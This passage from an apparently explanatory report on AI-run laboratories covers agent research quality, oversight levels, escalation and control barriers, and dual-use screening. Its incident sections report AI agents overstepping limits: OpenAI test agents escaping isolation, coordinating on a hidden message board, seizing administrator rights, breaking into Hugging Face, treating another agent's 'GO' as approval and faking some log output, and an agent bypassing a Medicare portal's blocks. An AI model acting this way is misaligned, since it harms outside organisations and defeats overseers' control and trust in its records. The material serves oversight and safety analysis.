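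Corrections also spread slowly. The copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a summary line claiming 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. An agent that read only the summary would retrieve the withdrawn claim.

### Open-ended research by agents

The A-Lab had a fixed list of targets, but agents now also attempt research in which nobody can say beforehand what a good answer looks like. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that agents approach expert level on exam-style questions but complete only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks. On some reproducibility benchmarks, agents scored worse than random guessing.

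Ordinary peer review isn't very reliable for judging such work either. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used stricter judges. They took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing. Scientists who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

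They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing their own computing problems. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much weaker. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It tried six signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

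Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the same failings. The result describes agents in mid-2026 and could go out of date quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. The research was also done entirely on computers, where experiments are quick to repeat. Agents that use robots might find it harder to recover from a poor early choice.

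### Whether a machine has made a discovery alone

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues concluded that no system had made and confirmed a new discovery end to end, citing several near misses. Agents had designed antibody fragments that bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus and proposed drugs that worked in laboratory tests, but people chose the problems and ran the experiments. In at least one celebrated case, the AI had worked out a mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published.

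King would date the first such discovery to 2009, when his group reported the results from Adam, its robot for studying yeast. Adam's builders chose its field of study and encoded the background knowledge, so the disagreement is mostly about what "end to end" includes.

Two newer results come closer than the cases the roadmap considered. In September, Chalmers University of Technology announced its yeast project under the headline "AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries" (Wik, 2026). But The Brighter Side of News reports that the researchers selected which hypotheses to test, covering five of 16 amino acids. Robots then grew the yeast under chemical stress. In one experiment, adding arginine to caffeine-treated yeast inhibited its growth more strongly. The group confirmed the result in its own laboratory.

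The other is the reaction that Gemini and Maria found in October. UA.News reports that by 1 November the team had shown that it works with a broad range of starting compounds. That is good evidence for the reaction, but a machine didn't confirm the discovery alone, since chemists had to diagnose the failed first round.

The gap has narrowed, but on a strict reading the July verdict still holds despite the newer results. A similar gap exists in research done on computers. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that could run a complete research cycle. Only one had outside validation built in, and it predates today's language-model agents.

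Anyone who wants to use one of these results should probably worry less about how much the machine did alone, because a reaction works or fails regardless of who loaded the plates. Having an outside laboratory repeat the work would be a better test of whether the result is true.

### What a complete record can't show

Provenance records make this kind of checking much easier because they show which data, model version, code and machine produced a result. A good record could have revealed early on that one of the A-Lab's targets was in its training data. Publishing the measurements also helps. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the structures only because the X-ray patterns were available.

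But a conclusion can be false even when provenance shows what ran. For example, a complete record of readings from a badly calibrated thermometer still gives the wrong temperatures. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and a review of their logs found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented anything. The agents' papers failed mainly because the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments, so rerunning the code would reproduce the numbers without supporting the claims.

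Rerunning the code on the same data can catch a typing mistake or a fabricated number. Showing that a measurement was a fluke requires new data, and showing that a correct measurement was misinterpreted requires someone to consider other explanations.

Modern detectors can produce so much data that software has to filter it before storage, and no one can later re-examine the signals it discards. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want records to include what the software removed and why. Researchers would then at least know where to repeat the measurement.

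### When a model reviews its own work

Using a language model to check results would be much cheaper, but the developers of ChemCrow, the chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably separate correct results from flawed ones, according to Ding and colleagues. Pal and Mueller also warn that automated reviewers "may reproduce similar errors". If a model wrongly treats two ingredients as compatible when it plans an experiment, it will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the plan. In the electrolyte example, that would be close to the bottom row of the table. A reviewing model from another supplier helps only if it makes different mistakes.

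In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, a separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' papers. It could see only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues therefore say they can't establish how accurate it was.

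The agents also responded poorly to serious objections, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed different data or a new method. One outside AI reviewer was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents mentioned this in their final reports.

Scores can look reasonable but be uninformative. Pal and Mueller examined 103 of the FARS papers, which an automated reviewer had scored. About three-quarters received between 5 and 6, a range labelled "acceptable". The papers may have been similar in quality, or the reviewer may have been unable to tell them apart. Either way, the scores give little help in choosing which papers to check when a scientist has time for only five.

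Self-review is still a useful filter because it takes little effort and can catch a missing comparison or a wrong unit before a week of robot time is wasted on a flawed experiment. But it shouldn't count as a second test of whether a result is true.

### Cheap replication

Robots could also do much of the checking. King expects AI scientists to make science more reproducible, although he warns that they could "automate error". A robot can follow the same written procedure every time, and a platform can send that procedure to another laboratory as code.

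Retesting could be very worthwhile. In the electrolyte example, the robots have already run 10,000 tests, so repeating the test on the 585 flagged mixtures adds less than 6% to their work. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chemists' work from eight years to less than a year and a half, although the second test misses nine good mixtures.

It is hard to make a check independent of the original experiment. If the A-Lab repeated its whole run, the X-ray patterns would probably look much the same, and the software would misread them again. Repetition on the same equipment mainly catches random errors, such as a spilled powder. To catch a systematic error, a second laboratory needs different instruments, ingredients from another supplier or another kind of measurement. The manual repeats in the Chan-Lam project were useful because they didn't depend on the robot.

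The software should also indicate when it can't interpret a result. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a newer agent for X-ray analysis that flags cases beyond its abilities instead of forcing a fit. With a similar feature, the A-Lab could have sent its ambiguous patterns to a chemist before publication.

Easier replication will help some fields much sooner than others. A second laboratory can repeat a conductivity measurement in minutes, but repeating a six-month battery test takes another six months. Someone also has to reserve the machine time and publish the failures. A laboratory director whose funding depends on new candidates may prefer to use the extra 6% to find more of them.

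Laboratories also need to know how often their tests are wrong. The 90% and 5% in the example are invented, and real error rates are often unknown. A laboratory could measure them by hiding known successes and known failures in every batch. If a test passed 12 of 100 known failures, its false-alarm rate would be about 12%, and only 7% of the flags in the example would be right. The same method would work for AI reviewers, which would need to be tested on good papers as well as bad ones.

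## How people supervise automated research

Somebody has to supervise the work as well as check the results, because a check comes too late if the experiment has already started a fire or an agent has already entered a computer without permission. In the electrolyte search, a chemist could read and approve each plan before the robot starts. She could also monitor the temperatures and the agent's messages while the experiment runs, have the power to stop it, or audit the records the next morning.

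Requiring a person's approval before a robot acts can prevent a bad action, but the robot has to wait. Monitoring an experiment as it runs helps only if somebody can act on a warning, and a technician who notices a gauge climbing may not have the authority to stop another group's experiment. An audit afterward is too late to prevent the original problem, but it can uncover one that everyone missed and keep it from happening again.

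### Autonomy levels

King's terms, such as "self-driving laboratory", describe what a system does. An autonomy level describes which decisions it may take without a person's approval. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework that researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and several other Chinese institutions published in February, defines six levels. The examples are estimates based on published descriptions, since the laboratories didn't grade themselves:

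| Level | What the AI may do | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Give advice | The Oak Ridge agent's advice on watering, which technicians carried out |
| 1, assisted | Act after a person approves each step | GPT-5.4 and Maria, whose experiments needed scientists' final approval |
| 2, human-on-the-loop | Act while a person monitors continuously | Coscientist, with researchers moving the plates |
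| 3, bounded | Act within strict limits, with a person on standby | PoLARIS and the A-Lab |
| 4, supervised | Work for long periods with occasional checks | FARS, which does research only on computers |
| 5, full | Act independently | None |

*Safe-SDL* describes level 5 as out of reach for now. At the lower levels, one system can operate at different levels for different tasks. The Oak Ridge agent only advised on plant care, but it could start a job on the Frontier supercomputer after a biologist confirmed the plan, which is closer to level 1.

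The Ginkgo protein project is harder to classify. Staff were present throughout to load and unload the machines, but they weren't necessarily checking whether the experiment was safe. Whether the project counts as level 2 or level 3 depends on what they had the time and authority to do, and papers rarely report that.

### 6,000 decisions an hour

Approving every action soon takes more people than a laboratory can hire. Suppose a platform runs 300 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour, such as starting a pump or submitting a simulation. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each of these 6,000 hourly actions, the platform needs 200 reviewers working at all times, or 600 people a day in eight-hour shifts.

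The usual remedy is escalation, in which software sends only doubtful actions to a person. If a platform takes 6,000 actions an hour and escalates 1% of them, reviewers get 60 decisions an hour. At two minutes each, these take 120 minutes. Two reviewers could handle that, but they would have no spare time and would struggle to clear any backlog, so three would be more realistic.

Nobody looks at the other 5,940 actions, so safety now depends on the escalation rule. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, or six an hour. A rule that catches 90% of them still misses about 14 a day. Hiring more reviewers won't help, because those 14 never reach a reviewer. An agent that wrongly treats an action as safe won't escalate it, so a separate program should decide what to escalate, using limits that the agent can't change.

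Reviewers can also approve whole plans. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey, an agent framework that requires a person to approve a plan before the agent uses any hardware. Each plan includes the steps, the resources they need and a safety assessment. If each plan covers 40 actions, the 300 agents produce 150 plans an hour, and the platform needs 25 reviewers when each review takes ten minutes. Approving plans works only if the agents follow them, so software has to compare each action with the approved plan.

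For written output, a person can look for patterns instead of reading everything. Pal and Mueller built their AIMC software to do this with the FARS papers. It groups the papers by topic and shows which weaknesses recur, so that a scientist can decide which papers to read. But a pattern appears only after many papers, and someone supervising a chemical reactor would need to catch problems sooner.

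### When approval becomes a formality

Approval is a formality when the reviewer would say yes to any plan. If the platform hired 20 reviewers instead of 200, each would have 12 seconds per decision, which is too little time to think. *Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight could become a formality as laboratories get faster and more complex. It adds that people become less alert when they have to watch too much data.

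Software development is further along this path. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They wrote far fewer per line on code from automated accounts. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, so this doesn't prove that people review less carefully.

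A laboratory could test its reviewers by hiding unsafe plans in the queue, such as one that mixes two incompatible chemicals. If reviewers approved 20 of 50 such plans, they would be stopping only 60% of them. The laboratory could also record how long reviewers spend on each plan, because someone who approves a ten-page plan in 15 seconds hasn't read it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. An independent auditor would pick the work and ask them to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, its development would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable, so even the prospect of an audit might help.

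### Bounded operation

*Safe-SDL* mainly addresses the risk that a language model will write a dangerous command that a machine will accept. In one example, the AI plans to inject a catalyst all at once. The command is valid, but a simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300°C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle. The safety software rejects the command, and the AI then plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

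In bounded operation, people set limits beforehand, such as a maximum pressure, chemicals that must never come into contact and places the robot arm may not enter. The AI can choose any experiment within these limits. A separate safety program simulates each command and checks it before the hardware carries it out. If an operation comes close to a limit, or the system encounters an unfamiliar situation, the software refers it to a person.

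For quantities that change continuously, such as temperature, the framework uses a control barrier function. This slows the system down as it approaches a limit. If h is the remaining safety margin, a common version of the rule is:

`dh/dt ≥ −γh`

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ sets how cautious the controller is. The margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to what is left. Suppose the limit is 80°C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60°C, the margin is 20 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 2 degrees a minute. At 78°C, it may rise by only 0.2. If the AI requests 5 degrees a minute at 60°C, the controller allows 2, the closest safe value.

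This guarantee holds only if the cooling is strong enough and the model of the reaction is accurate. A new reaction that releases far more heat than predicted could still exceed the limit. There is also little evidence from real laboratories. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst example a documented case but doesn't say where or when it happened, and it leaves deployment results to a future version.

### What 300 clean runs can show

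Under *Safe-SDL*, a system can move from level 2 to level 3 after enough operations ("typically hundreds") without an incident. If it later causes an incident or breaks a limit, it automatically drops to a lower level, and people must find the cause and verify a fix before it can move up again. This is better than promoting systems on a fixed schedule, but hundreds of operations isn't very many.

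Suppose a system completes 300 runs without an incident. If each run has the same chance p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of getting 300 clean runs is:

`(1 − p)^300`

If 1% of runs caused an incident, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be about 5%. So 300 runs without an incident give 95% confidence that the incident rate is below about 1%. A laboratory that does 2,000 runs a day could still have about 20 incidents a day.

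The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. A system with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time and then cause about two incidents a day.

The upper bound on the incident rate per run is about three divided by the number of clean runs. To be 95% confident of less than one incident a day, the laboratory would need 6,000 clean runs, or three days at full speed. To be equally confident of less than one a year, it would need about 2.2 million, or three years at full speed. Even one explosion a year is too many, so a clean record can't be the only protection against serious accidents.

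The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. Mixing salt and water 300 times doesn't show that a robot can handle lithium. *Safe-SDL* partly allows for this by granting autonomy only within set limits and escalating unfamiliar situations. But the software must recognise these situations, and 300 routine runs don't test whether it can. The count should probably also restart when a laboratory replaces the AI model, even if the agent's code stays the same.

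### Permissions, interlocks and stopping safely

Some safeguards work even when nobody is paying attention. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that analyses plant images can read them but can't delete them or start a robot. Narrow, short-lived credentials, like those Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend, help enforce these limits.

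A physical interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action regardless of what the software commands, such as a switch that cuts power to a furnace when its door opens. Relief valves and rupture discs protect pressure vessels in a similar way, releasing pressure even if every computer has failed. Such protection is essential for processes too fast for a person to stop. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating method that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

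Stopping the software may not make a running reaction safe, because the ingredients already in the vessel will keep reacting. If the stop command also turns off the cooling or the stirrer, the mixture may get hotter. Adding an ingredient slowly makes stopping more useful. If a robot pumps it in evenly over 30 minutes and someone stops the pump after 10, two-thirds of the ingredient is still outside the vessel.

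People should work out a separate shutdown procedure for each experiment in advance. For a reaction that gives off heat, the right procedure might be to stop adding ingredients but continue cooling and stirring until the temperature falls.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and the test was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

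OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe what its staff saw:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
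| 5 July | An alert after an outage, and signs that agents had gained administrator control of a shared service | Staff took the service offline and revoked credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
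| 20 July | Evidence that linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began a wider shutdown |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took at least a week to discover its own involvement. By then it had missed several chances to stop them. On 5 July, staff treated the problem mainly as a security flaw to repair, and the agents soon found another way out.

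OpenAI already had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

An approval system also needs to confirm that approval came from a person. One agent recognised that it wasn't supposed to run code on Hugging Face's system and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated the message as authorisation.

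Stopping the agents took days. Staff began ending the tests on 19 July and reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models. They then found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 300 agents in the earlier example would take 3,000 actions in that time, which helps explain why OpenAI wants shutdowns to eventually become automatic in serious cases.

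Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).

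In one investigation, more than 7% of about 1,300 records of agents' work contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original records. An audit is much less useful if agents can edit the evidence, so laboratories should store their logs where agents can't change them.

The investigation didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or check OpenAI's own report, so the account of what staff saw comes from the company. According to The Decoder, METR says a full independent investigation should also examine the safeguards and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

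### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine exceeded its permissions on an Australian government website, a Medicare statistics portal that researchers use for aggregated data. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

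The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in discovering and reporting the breach is more worrying. Government systems failed to detect the breach, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI gave no notice until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That was 12 weeks after the breach.

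Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents released in November show OpenAI had a record of the activity by 12 August. Government staff saw the company's email on 11 September, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An audit can find activity that monitoring missed, but the affected institution can't respond until somebody tells the right person.

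### How much this applies to laboratories

The Hugging Face case is a poor guide to how often a scientific agent would misbehave. The test asked models to exploit software, which an agent that studies battery materials shouldn't normally be asked to do. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. The company later found that its standard instructions and software could make such misbehaviour more than 100 times less common in the same kind of test.

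Impossible tasks were a major cause of the intrusion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Scientists also often ask questions that have no answer. An agent searching for an electrolyte that is cheap, safe and highly conductive may be looking for something that doesn't exist. It needs to be able to report failure without losing credit, and OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

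Scientific platforms also resemble OpenAI's tests in using shared services. OpenAI had given agents in many separate tests the same credential for downloading software, and they used it to exchange messages. A scientific platform could avoid this by giving each agent its own short-lived credential with limited permissions. That wouldn't have been enough in July, because the agents went on to obtain administrator rights that nobody had given them. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent safeguards, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all.

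The Medicare case is closer to ordinary research, since the agent was gathering statistics from a data service. A platform with many restricted datasets will regularly deny agents access. Its operators should stop any agent that tries to get around a denial, even when the data is harmless.

Darío Gil told FedScoop in February that the Genesis teams were using AI to simulate attacks on their own systems and test the defences. That is a good start, particularly if the tests include attacks by agents that already have permission to use the platform, since defences designed to keep outsiders out won't stop them.

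No comparable breakout on a scientific platform appears to have become public. *Safe-SDL* does list accidents in self-driving laboratories, including overheated reactions, robot collisions, mistaken materials and biological experiments with compromised containment. It gives no numbers, so nobody can calculate a rate. Most of the accidents seem to be errors in planning or sensing, not cases of an agent working around a refusal.

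In one case, an AI-directed chemical synthesis made an unwanted by-product along with its target. The two had the same mass, so the instrument couldn't tell them apart. The system carried on as though the step had worked and ended up with a complex mixture. A person approving the next step from the same measurement would probably have made the same mistake.

### Should supervision match risk or limit speed?

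*Safe-SDL* largely argues that supervision should match risk. A reviewer who has to approve every transfer of salt water will be less alert to a dangerous plan, so the laboratory should save reviewers' attention for hazardous or unfamiliar experiments. But this requires judging risk accurately. A search for health-spending statistics would seem harmless on almost any scale. OpenAI's staff investigated a real warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

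Bodkin and colleagues propose instead that development at AI companies proceed only as fast as the responsible people can understand it. A laboratory could use a similar rule and delay each round of experiments until a scientist can explain the previous one. Running fewer experiments could reduce incidents even if nobody can predict which runs will go wrong. If 1% of runs cause an incident, reducing runs from 2,000 a day to 200 would lower incidents from 20 a day to two.

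The main objection to a speed limit is that most of the 1,800 lost runs would have been harmless, and one might have found a better battery. A limit also doesn't make each accident less severe, and one explosion can destroy a laboratory. Supporters can reply that weak supervision also delays research. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training and reported significant costs and delays to its research.

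A laboratory could reasonably match the pace of its automated experiments to its reviewers' capacity. Three reviewers who need two minutes per decision can handle 90 escalations (decisions the software refers to a person) an hour. If more arrive, the software would hold back new experiments until the reviewers catch up. Routine work would rarely reach this limit, but unfamiliar experiments would run slowly at first because they trigger more escalations. Holding back an experiment before it starts also avoids having to stop a reaction halfway through.

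## How dangerous experiments are screened

Some experiments are dangerous even when they are well supervised and go to plan. Dual-use research has results or methods that could be used for both good and harm. For example, knowing how a virus escapes the immune system can help people design a vaccine or make a more dangerous virus. Much of biology and chemistry is dual-use by this broad definition, so screening has to identify the small part where the possible harm is severe.

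Research can cause harm by accident, as in 1979, when anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. It can also be deliberately misused. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five. Another 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million. An experiment can also create a hazard that nobody foresaw. In the electrolyte search, for example, an ordinary-looking mixture might give off a toxic gas.

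Each kind of harm requires different measures. Biosafety measures, such as sealed cabinets and careful training, prevent accidents but don't stop a well-trained person who means harm. Biosecurity measures, such as identity checks, might stop that person. Controlling unforeseen hazards mostly depends on somebody noticing an odd result and stopping. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore requires federally funded researchers to halt at once if their work unexpectedly seems to meet its definition of dangerous research, and to report it within 24 hours.

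### Six places to check a request

A platform or its suppliers can check a request at several points between the login and the published paper:

| What is checked | What a check can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | A false identity, or a person or organisation on a government list | A genuine researcher with bad intentions |
| Stated purpose | An honest description of a dangerous plan | A lie, or a hazard the researcher hasn't recognised |
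| Model output | An openly dangerous question or answer | Harm that depends on what the user does elsewhere |
| Ordered material | DNA or a chemical that matches a known hazard | A hazard that nobody has catalogued |
| Instrument command | Unsafe heat, pressure or combinations of chemicals | A harmful product made safely |
| Published result | Details that would help others repeat dangerous work | Work that nobody submits for publication |

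Asking researchers about the purpose of an experiment works mainly when they are honest, but it is still worthwhile because most dangerous proposals probably come from researchers who mean well. In a closed loop, where software chooses each new experiment based on earlier results, the reviewer has to judge the limits of the search instead of a list of experiments.

A model supplier can refuse a dangerous request, but only when people use the model through its service. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model has to provide its own checks. Physical materials are easier to control because a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA screening, so they have a stake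 in the subject.

A customer orders DNA by sending a supplier a text file containing its sequence of letters. Screening software traditionally checks whether the sequence resembles those of known pathogens and toxins. But AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks less like known ones. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some redesigned sequences got past the screening software in computer-based tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be harmful, and screening companies released fixes before the paper came out.

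The alternative is to screen for function, meaning what a sequence does. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that a federal standard would switch from resemblance to function on 13 October, though officials had not yet issued the promised guidance. Function is a better test in principle because it is what makes a sequence harmful. But the function of an unfamiliar protein is difficult to predict, so suppliers will probably have to send a larger number of uncertain cases to a person.

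### Why safety software can miss a poison

A chemistry laboratory can't rely on its accident controls to prevent misuse. The limits in *Safe-SDL* help prevent fires, but someone trying to make a poison would also want to avoid a fire, so a careful plan could pass every safety check. To detect the misuse, the software would also have to predict the product and recognise it as harmful.

Lists of controlled chemicals help identify known poisons but not new ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model was set to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and compounds that appeared to be new. The researchers made none of them, and many might have been impossible to make or less toxic than predicted.

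That search took place entirely on a computer, so no supplier or robotic laboratory could have stopped it. They could have intervened only when somebody ordered ingredients or asked a machine to combine them. Many chemical ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, which makes a suspicious order harder to recognise than an order for a long stretch of DNA from a dangerous virus.

### A project divided among four facilities

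Someone could divide a harmful project into four parts and send each to a different facility. If each part is also a normal step in harmless research, staff at all four facilities could approve their parts and be right to do so, given the information they have.

DNA suppliers face a version of this problem, because even a supplier with excellent records may know nothing about a customer's orders from other companies. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a report on screening, asks how suppliers or third parties can detect a suspicious order that a customer has split among several companies.

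A connected platform could help by letting one reviewer compare a customer's requests for all four parts of an experiment. Suppose 1% of customers have an innocent reason to request each part. A facility that investigated everyone who requested its part would investigate one customer in 100. If the requests were independent, only one customer in 100 million would request all four parts for innocent reasons (0.01⁴), so investigating only that combination would cause almost no false alarms.

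Real requests aren't independent, because a laboratory that needs one step often needs the next. Suppose one innocent customer in 100 requests the first part, half of those request the second, half of those request the third, and half of those request the fourth. One innocent customer in 800 will then match the full pattern. That is fewer false alarms than flagging everyone who requests the first part, but a platform with 80,000 customers would still have 100 innocent people to investigate.

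The comparison also works only if somebody knows which combinations are dangerous and can connect all four requests to the same person. Companies may object to having their requests compared, since the requests could reveal what they are developing. A list of dangerous combinations would also need protection.

A platform can also make the divided project easier. Without one, the person has to approach four institutions, satisfy the staff at each and convert the results between formats. On a platform, one login may be enough, and an agent can transfer the results between facilities. Each transfer the agent automates removes a chance for someone to question the work.

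Whether the platform is safer overall depends on whether reviewers can compare requests across facilities as easily as agents can combine results. At present, combining results seems easier, since Li and colleagues found that each DOE facility monitors only its own jobs. It would make sense to require a joint review before one agent can order physical experiments at several facilities, at least for work with pathogens or highly toxic chemicals.

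The computational and laboratory parts of a project can also fall under different rules. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, ask who would oversee private scientists who use federal models or data but do their laboratory work independently. The July 2026 policy only partly answers this question. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The policy applies if someone then proposes to make the resulting organism with federal money, but it only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

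### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

In June 2026, technology executives and scientists signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies make some of these AI systems.

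The most direct evidence is less alarming. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave laboratory work to 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models available in mid-2025. Few completed the core task, whether they had AI (5.2%) or not (6.6%).

But those percentages reflect very few successes, apparently four among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the results almost equal. On these counts, a standard 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. Hong and colleagues' estimate of the benefit for each step also had a wide interval. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't make the work easy, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

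Newer models might also help novices more. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis in which SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research organisation RAND studied the conversations from a 2025 novice trial, apparently the same one, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. People had often attributed the novices' difficulties to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. A better model could give fewer wrong instructions, even though it can't improve a novice's manual skill.

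Robots could reduce the need for manual skill. A customer of an automated laboratory doesn't have to measure tiny volumes or keep samples clean, so a trial in which people did everything by hand is weak evidence of what the same people could do with robots. AI's designs are also improving. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and the research could lead to new treatments.

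Specialists made and tested the viruses, and Ginkgo's staff had to prepare ingredients and program the machines before GPT-5 could do anything in their laboratory. These projects therefore do not show that a novice could now combine such designs with a robot and skip the expertise. Ginkgo's staff are also a safeguard, because they can refuse a strange request. A useful next trial would give novices a current model and a robotic laboratory, assign them a harmless task, and measure how much help they needed from the staff.

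### Who is allowed to use a cloud laboratory

Staff at a cloud laboratory may never meet the customer, and mostly have just an account name, a payment and some code. They may miss warning signs that a supervisor in an ordinary laboratory might notice, such as a colleague working at odd hours or avoiding questions. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that combining capable AI models with remotely accessible laboratories raises dual-use concerns that existing policy doesn't address.

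New federal rules require DNA suppliers to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A cloud laboratory could build on these rules by confirming a customer's identity and employer, asking for the purpose of the experiment, and requiring a named person to take responsibility for any AI agent that sends requests. It could then limit new customers to low-risk experiments at first. These checks would not reveal whether an established scientist planned to misuse the service.

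Cloud laboratories have an advantage over DNA suppliers because they carry out the experiment and record the result, whereas a supplier usually doesn't know what happens to the DNA it ships. A cloud laboratory's staff can check whether an experiment's code matches its stated purpose. But a laboratory with many instruments can run an enormous variety of experiments, and nobody has a list of dangerous procedures comparable to the databases of dangerous sequences. Some customers also choose a cloud laboratory partly for confidentiality and may resist explaining their work in detail.

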